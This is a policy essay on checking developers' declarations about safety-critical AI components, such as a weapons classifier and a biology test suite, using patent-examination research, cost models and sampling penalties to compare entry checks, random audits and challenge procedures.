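Checking declarations at registration can prevent harm that a later correction can't undo. If the chatbot maker and a rival agree not to release any model that scores above 50% on the biology suite, their protection from antitrust law might depend on the suite being safety-critical. A court might find two years later that the suite measures little more than general knowledge. By then customers would have waited all that time for better models without being any safer. Checks at registration also discourage false declarations, as they probably do in patent pools.

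But a removal test with skilled attackers is expensive and can take weeks. If the company had to wait for the result before switching on a new classifier, the public would be less protected in the meantime. A register should therefore let the company use the component immediately and withhold only the safety-critical status until the test is finished. A check at registration can also go out of date as the component changes, because people may assume that the classifier approved in March is still the one running in June.

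In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission tried to deal with change by combining assessments before a system goes on the market with monitoring afterwards. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) broadly welcomed this approach but wanted the law to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria and add safeguards where companies assess themselves.

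A dispute-triggered check, like the one in Article 80 of the final Act, limits reviewers' work to declarations that matter enough for someone to contest. The challenger may also bring the best evidence, such as a working jailbreak, and the reviewer examines the component in its current form. But the challenger needs information, standing (the right to bring a challenge) and a reason to act. A customer whose request is refused can't tell whether the classifier or the model refused it. A rival may suspect from its own products that such a classifier adds little, but it can't switch off another developer's classifier to test this.

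### Lemley's "rational ignorance"

*Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Lemley 2001) is the classic defence of light checks at registration. US patent examiners spent an average of 18 hours on each application, and courts invalidated 46% of the issued patents whose validity they ruled on. Lemley agreed that the office issued many bad patents but argued that it was usually not worth finding out which ones. At most about 2% of patents led to a lawsuit, and fewer than 0.2% reached trial. Owners let nearly two-thirds lapse early by not paying maintenance fees.

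Lemley estimated the effect of giving patent examiners 36 hours instead of 18. He assumed that the average cost of processing a new application would rise from $20,000 to $30,000, mostly in office fees and lawyers' bills. Even with 10% fewer applications, the total would rise by $1.52 billion a year. He also assumed that the office would issue 10% fewer patents, saving $262 million of the $2.62 billion that companies spent each year on patent lawsuits and licensing negotiations. He calculated that the extra money could instead pay for more than 1,000 additional hours of work on validity for every patent that ended up in litigation.

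Lemley acknowledged that several of these figures were guesses, so he tried others. If the extra hours allowed examiners to catch every patent that a court would have found invalid, the saving would still be only $1.21 billion. He also considered companies that pay for a licence to a bad patent because fighting it would cost more. He estimated that at most $443 million a year of these payments could be avoided, which would raise his original saving to $705 million, less than half the cost.

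Lemley took the objection about delay more seriously and accepted that it was valid. Court decisions on a patent's validity came an average of 8.6 years after the patent was issued. But he pointed out that longer examinations would delay all 275,000 applications a year, while better screening would remove the uncertainty for only a couple of hundred litigated patents.

### Frakes and Wasserman's reply

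In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) replaced several of Lemley's 2001 guesses with estimates and reached the opposite conclusion. They used the fact that examiners get less time per application with each promotion. For an application about artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 had 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 had 23.4. The office assigns applications to examiners largely at random, so senior examiners don't systematically get weaker ones.

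Frakes and Wasserman tracked patent examiners through their promotions, using data on 3.9 million applications from 2001 to 2017 and adjusting for experience. Examiners granted more patents as promotions reduced their time per application. Applications reviewed by examiners at pay grade GS-14 later led to lawsuits 78% more often than those reviewed at GS-7. The researchers used these patterns to estimate the effect of doubling every examiner's time.

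| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in patents granted | 10% (assumed) | 27% |
| Fall in litigation costs | 10% (assumed) | 44% |
| Applicants' legal costs | Higher | $301 million lower |
| Total cost per year | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Total saving per year | $262 million | $904 million |

The $904 million consists of $491 million from fewer lawsuits, $112 million from fewer challenges at the patent office's own tribunal and $301 million in applicants' legal costs. Frakes and Wasserman discounted the first two figures because those savings would arrive years later.

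The higher litigation saving would not have changed Lemley's conclusion by itself. Cutting his $2.62 billion litigation estimate by 44% would save $1.15 billion, less than his $1.52 billion estimate for the cost of longer examinations. The two sides differ mainly over what applicants would pay their lawyers. Lemley expected longer examinations to produce more objections for lawyers to answer. Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners with more time needed fewer rounds of correspondence, about 0.56 fewer per application if their time doubled. Without the $301 million this would save, their estimated savings would total $603 million, slightly less than the cost. But they also left out the higher prices that customers pay because of invalid patents, and counting those would strengthen their case.

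A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, calls their figures the most evidence-based so far but questions whether the patent office could hire thousands more examiners as good as its present ones. The reviewer also thinks $660 million looks low beside the office's budget of nearly $3 billion for patent work, and favours gradual increases with proper trials over an immediate doubling.

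The case for spending more time is stronger for patents that matter a great deal and are hard to judge. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), Frakes and Wasserman studied drug patents, including secondary patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes the drug. When a promotion cut an examiner's time, the share of the examiner's secondary patents that the European Patent Office also allowed fell by about 10 percentage points. They found no such effect for patents on active ingredients, which are easier to check.

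Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving examiners 50% more time for one year's secondary drug patents would bring generic competition forward by a combined 16.9 years across the affected drugs. The savings on lawsuits alone would exceed the patent office's extra costs. They caution that the overall benefit depends on how many new drugs would go undeveloped because companies expected generic competition sooner.

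### Do disputes reach the false declarations that matter?

Lemley's argument relies on a feature of patents that safety declarations don't always share. A bad patent usually does little harm until its owner demands money, and the demand alerts someone with a reason to challenge it. If the chatbot maker falsely claims that its classifier isn't critical and so avoids a duty to maintain it, nobody notifies the people at risk from a weapons attack, so the chance of a dispute is almost unrelated to the harm.

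Even with patents, checking only when there is a dispute misses many bad ones. In *Patent Screening, Innovation, and Welfare*, Schankerman and Schuett (2020) modeled the US patent system with courts that never make mistakes. They count a patent as low-quality if the inventor would have developed the invention without it. In their simulations, only 17% of low-quality patents were valuable enough to risk a challenge, and the owners of about two-thirds of those avoided a challenge by offering the competitor good terms. Even perfect courts would therefore have a chance to strike down at most about 6% of low-quality patents.

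Similarly, if a rival threatened to dispute the biology suite's status, the chatbot maker could invite that rival to join the agreement on releases and share its benefits. Everyone else would still have to wait for the models.

Another problem is that a challenger pays for a benefit that others share. *Incentives to Challenge and Defend Patents*, a 2004 paper by Farrell and Merges quoted in IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004), describes a "grave imbalance" between the incentives of a patent's owner and those of a potential challenger. A company that gets a bad patent struck down also frees its competitors from it, so each may wait for another to act.

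Schankerman and Schuett also simulated a patent office that registered every application without examining it. Welfare was 5.2% lower than under the current system, and lower than with no patents at all, even though the simulation still assumed perfect courts. Any register that grants valuable rights automatically could also reduce welfare, but a simulation of the patent system can't show how large the loss would be for AI components.

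The simulations also give some support to those who worry about too many disputes. In them, litigation cost far more than the harm it removed, so society would have been better off with fewer court challenges. More examination helped partly by making challenges less common, because competitors had more reason to trust a patent that had passed.

### A simple cost model

The choice depends on how often declarations are false, how much harm the false ones do and how likely a dispute is to remove them. The following quantities are enough for a rough comparison:

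- q is the share of declarations that are false;
- L is the loss from a false declaration that stays on the register;
- c is the cost of an entry check;
- s is the share of false declarations that the check catches;
- r is the share of true declarations that the check wrongly rejects, and R is the cost of each such rejection;
- d is the chance that someone successfully disputes a false declaration, and k is the cost of the dispute.

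With entry checks alone, the average cost per declaration is c + q(1 − s)L + (1 − q)rR. The terms are the check itself, the false declarations it misses and the true ones it rejects. With disputes alone, the average cost is q[(1 − d)L + dk]. Entry checks are therefore cheaper when

c + (1 − q)rR < q[(s − d)L + dk].

This example uses q = 0.3, L = 100, c = 10, s = 0.9, r = 0.05, R = 20 and k = 20. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI components.

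| | Disputes remove 20% of false declarations | Disputes remove 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Left side of the inequality | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Right side of the inequality | 22.2 | 7.8 |
| Total cost with entry checks | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Total cost with disputes | 25.2 | 10.8 |

In the first case, checking declarations at registration is better than waiting for disputes, but in the second it is worse. The two approaches cost the same when disputes remove about 68% of false declarations, far more than Schankerman and Schuett's simulations would suggest for patents.

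The size of the loss matters just as much. L might be 1,000 for a classifier that blocks weapons requests. The right side is then 34.8 even when disputes remove 80% of false declarations, so an entry check is easily worth its cost. For a filter that blocks insults, L might be only 10. The right side is then 3.3 even when disputes remove just 20% of false declarations, so the check costs more than it saves.

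The model leaves out delay and unfounded disputes, which makes relying on disputes look better than it is. In the table's right-hand column, the cost of relying on disputes rises from 10.8 to 22.8 if half the loss has already happened by the time a challenger wins. If there is no delay but competitors also dispute one in five true declarations, at the same cost of 20 each, the total rises by 2.8, which removes nearly all the advantage over entry checks. However, the model also ignores the time developers lose waiting for an entry check.

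### How large must the penalty be if only a sample is checked?

An authority could check a random sample instead of every declaration, and rely on penalties to deter false ones. If it samples 5% of declarations and catches 90% of the false ones in the sample, a false declaration has a 4.5% chance of being caught. A developer who cheats therefore has a 95.5% chance of keeping the gain, G, and a 4.5% chance of losing it and paying a penalty, F. Cheating stops being worthwhile when 0.045F is greater than 0.955G, so the penalty must be more than about 21 times the gain.

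If the safety-critical label were worth $1 million to the chatbot maker, the penalty would have to exceed $21 million. A voluntary register could hardly impose that. It could exclude the company, but that would deter a false declaration only if future registration were worth a great deal to the company. If the authority sampled 20% of declarations, the penalty would have to exceed only about $4.6 million. If the law capped penalties at three times the gain, the authority would have to sample about 28%.

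The calculation also assumes that the authority can punish every false declaration it finds. If it must prove that the developer lied, and can do so only half the time, the multiple doubles to about 42. Punishing honest mistakes too would avoid this problem but would be unfair, particularly because the check would wrongly reject some true declarations. A reasonable compromise would be to remove false entries whatever the reason, repeat the test before imposing any penalty, and reserve large penalties for developers who lied or ignored their own evidence.

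Sampling works better against developers that make many declarations. If a company makes 20 false declarations, a 5% sample has about a 60% chance of exposing at least one. If finding one led the authority to check all the company's others, large-scale cheating would become risky even with modest penalties. Sampling would do much less to deter a start-up with one component.

A random sample also shows how common false declarations are. If 60 of 200 sampled declarations were false, the share on the whole register would probably be between 24% and 37%, assuming the reviewers made no mistakes. In the cost model, when disputes remove only 20% of false declarations, entry checks become worthwhile once about 15% of declarations are false. The authority could therefore start with a sample and extend entry checks if it found many false declarations.

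### Combining the checks

No register has to choose only one approach. A mixed design might look like this:

| Check | Where it applies | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Every declaration | A missing version number, test result or cut-off | A detailed but false claim |
| Full entry check | Declarations with large effects | A redundant classifier, or a test suite that managers ignore | Anything that changes later |
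| Random sample | The remaining declarations | False entries that nobody has a reason to dispute | Most individual false entries |
| Open challenge | Any declaration | Faults that outsiders or staff know about | Faults that nobody reports |
| Re-check | Declarations affected by a material change | A replaced classifier | Changes that the company conceals |

The completeness check would take little effort, and software could do most of it. For the weapons classifier, the entry would have to state the harm, the smallest increase in risk that counts as material, the products the classifier protects, the version's fingerprint and the result of a removal test. For the biology suite, the entry would also have to include the rule that ties the score to a decision. Passing the check wouldn't show that any of the entry was true, but a complete entry would give a challenger something specific to dispute.

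Declarations with the most at stake should get a full check at registration. Kalkar and colleagues suggest criteria for deciding which AI systems need independent verification, including how severe and reversible the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether existing oversight is good enough. Whoever runs the register would also have to consider what the developer gains from safety-critical status. The weapons classifier would qualify for a full check because of the potential harm, and the biology suite would qualify if an antitrust exemption depended on its status. An insult filter could go into the sample.

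Developers' behaviour may also help to identify important declarations early. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) found that applications for drug patents that later ended up in court often differed from others from the start. They tended to belong to large families of related patents, and their owners often paid for faster examination and were more likely to argue with an initial rejection than to narrow their claims. A register's staff might similarly look harder at a company that files ten overlapping declarations and asks for an urgent decision. But companies would learn to avoid obvious signals, so some checks should stay random.

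Allowing disputes after an entry check is also worthwhile if a dispute costs less than the loss it prevents. In the cost model, disputes lower the total cost with entry checks from 13.7 to 13.2 when they remove 20% of the remaining false declarations, and to 11.8 when they remove 80%.

### How a challenge should work

Competitors, customers, independent researchers and the company's own staff should all be able to challenge a declaration, because the people with the best information may not be those who suffer the loss. To limit nuisance challenges, the register could require specific evidence and charge a small fee that it refunds if the challenge has merit. Evidence might be a set of prompts that get past the classifier, a product that bypasses it or an internal message showing that managers released a model despite a failed test.

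The procedure also has to be cheap, and challengers shouldn't lose rights by using it. When Lemley wrote, taking a patent lawsuit through trial and appeal typically cost each side about $1.5 million. Congress had recently let outsiders take part in re-examining patents at the patent office, but hardly anyone did, because challengers gave up the right to contest the patent's validity in later litigation. *Benefits and Costs of an Opposition Process* describes a proposed alternative, closer to Europe's, that would let a company challenge a patent cheaply and on broader grounds before investing in a product that might infringe it. Schankerman and Schuett estimate that the cheaper patent tribunal the United States later created raised welfare by 0.8%. A researcher who loses a challenge over the chatbot's classifier should be free to challenge again with new evidence.

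The burden of proof should depend on how thoroughly someone has already checked the declaration. The Hamilton Project's *Aligning Patent Presumptions with the Reality of Patent Review* argues that the strong legal presumption in favour of issued patents often prevents worthwhile re-examination. Checking that a declaration is complete gives no reason to presume that it is true. If a declaration has had only that check and a challenger raises a specific doubt, the developer should have to prove its claim, since it controls the system and can run the removal test. If an independent reviewer has already run a full test, the challenger should have to show that the test was flawed or that something has changed.

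Deadlines have to be short because the component may not be in use for long. The register could take two weeks to decide whether a challenge is specific enough, give the developer a month to answer and allow two months for any new test. Even this might take longer than the gap between two models. The developer shouldn't be able to end a dispute by replacing the component a week before the decision, so the reviewer should be able to test the replacement and rule on both. This timetable would be hard to keep without enough qualified testers.

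Confidentiality is harder to manage than in a patent case, where the patent is public. A challenger may have a jailbreak that would help real attackers, and the company can't publish its biology questions without letting future models learn the answers. Both could submit their material privately to an independent tester, who would publish the result and the reasons but leave out the dangerous details. The public entry should still include the claim, the cut-off, the date and the version. Rivals shouldn't get access to trade secrets by filing a challenge, and employees who provide evidence need protection from retaliation.

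Keeping a component's safety-critical status until a dispute is resolved rewards weak declarations, as the Orange Book's automatic delay of generic drugs does. But if every complaint suspended the status, rivals would complain just to trigger a suspension. It would make more sense for a reviewer to take an early look and suspend the status only if the declaration is probably false. The classifier should keep running throughout, since the dispute is about its legal status and switching it off could put people at risk.

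### When to check again

A declaration needs a re-check when something changes that could alter the answer. For the weapons classifier, the triggers could include:

- new weights or new routing rules;
- a new underlying model, which may refuse more or fewer requests itself;
- a new product or interface that uses the same model;
- the addition or removal of another filter;
- a published attack that defeats the classifier, or an incident in which it failed.

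Several of these changes leave the classifier's code untouched but can still make a true importance claim false, or the reverse. A register that tracked only the fingerprint would miss them. Developers should therefore have to report changes to the surrounding system too, and declarations should expire after a fixed period in case a change goes unreported. Kalkar and colleagues describe a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, that would require an assessment of large developers every six months.

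Frequent full checks could cost more than they save. In the cost model, suppose disputes remove 20% of false declarations, the loss of 100 builds up evenly over a year, and the company replaces its classifier every three months. Each check then protects against a loss of only 25. The right side of the inequality falls from 22.2 to about 6.5, so a full check costing 10 is no longer worthwhile, but a lighter re-check costing 3, perhaps replaying a stored set of attacks, still would be. The reviewer could save the full check for major changes and for cases where the re-check gave a worse result.

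Someone also has to decide which changes are material. A precise rule, such as "any change to the weights", is easy to enforce but would cover trivial updates and miss some important ones. A broad principle, such as "any change that could affect the level of risk", covers more but leaves the judgement to the developer. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with principles for the most advanced AI, because the risks change quickly and regulators know too little to write good detailed rules. It also recommends close oversight of how developers apply the principles. Boeing's outdated certification documents for MCAS show why such oversight matters. A register could combine the two approaches by listing changes that always count as material and requiring a short written explanation whenever the developer decides another change doesn't.

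### Over-declaring and under-declaring

If safety-critical status brings a benefit, the chatbot maker has to apply for it, so a check at registration can stop a false claim before the maker benefits from it. The agreement not to release models that score above 50% on the biology suite should get antitrust protection only after a reviewer has confirmed that the suite detects dangerous models and that the companies' release decisions depend on the score. If the tests revealed an urgent danger, the companies might need immediate protection for a short pause, say 60 days, while the reviewer did this work. Competitors outside the agreement and customers waiting for the models would have good reason to challenge it afterwards.

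If the status brings a duty, the company can avoid a check at registration by not declaring the classifier. Sampling the register would miss it too. The authority would instead have to choose chatbots at random and ask their developers to list every component that blocks, tests for or monitors a serious harm. Developers should have to give a reason for each component they consider non-critical. The EU already requires something like this for whole systems, through its register of systems that providers say are not high-risk.

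The chatbot maker might answer that its weapons classifier isn't critical because the model refuses nearly all such requests without it. A reviewer could check that with a removal test. If the result supported the company, as it might well do, the duty shouldn't apply. If a dispute began before the test, the company could keep the classifier running, record any changes and report failures until the result was known, without getting full approval for every update. These temporary duties would be a small burden if the company turned out to be right.

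Finding under-declared components would depend heavily on developers' own staff. A company that pays to comply with the rules has some reason to complain about a competitor that doesn't comply, but it would rarely know what the competitor had left out. An engineer who has seen dangerous answers increase sharply during a classifier outage would know, and should be able to report the omission confidentially and without full proof.
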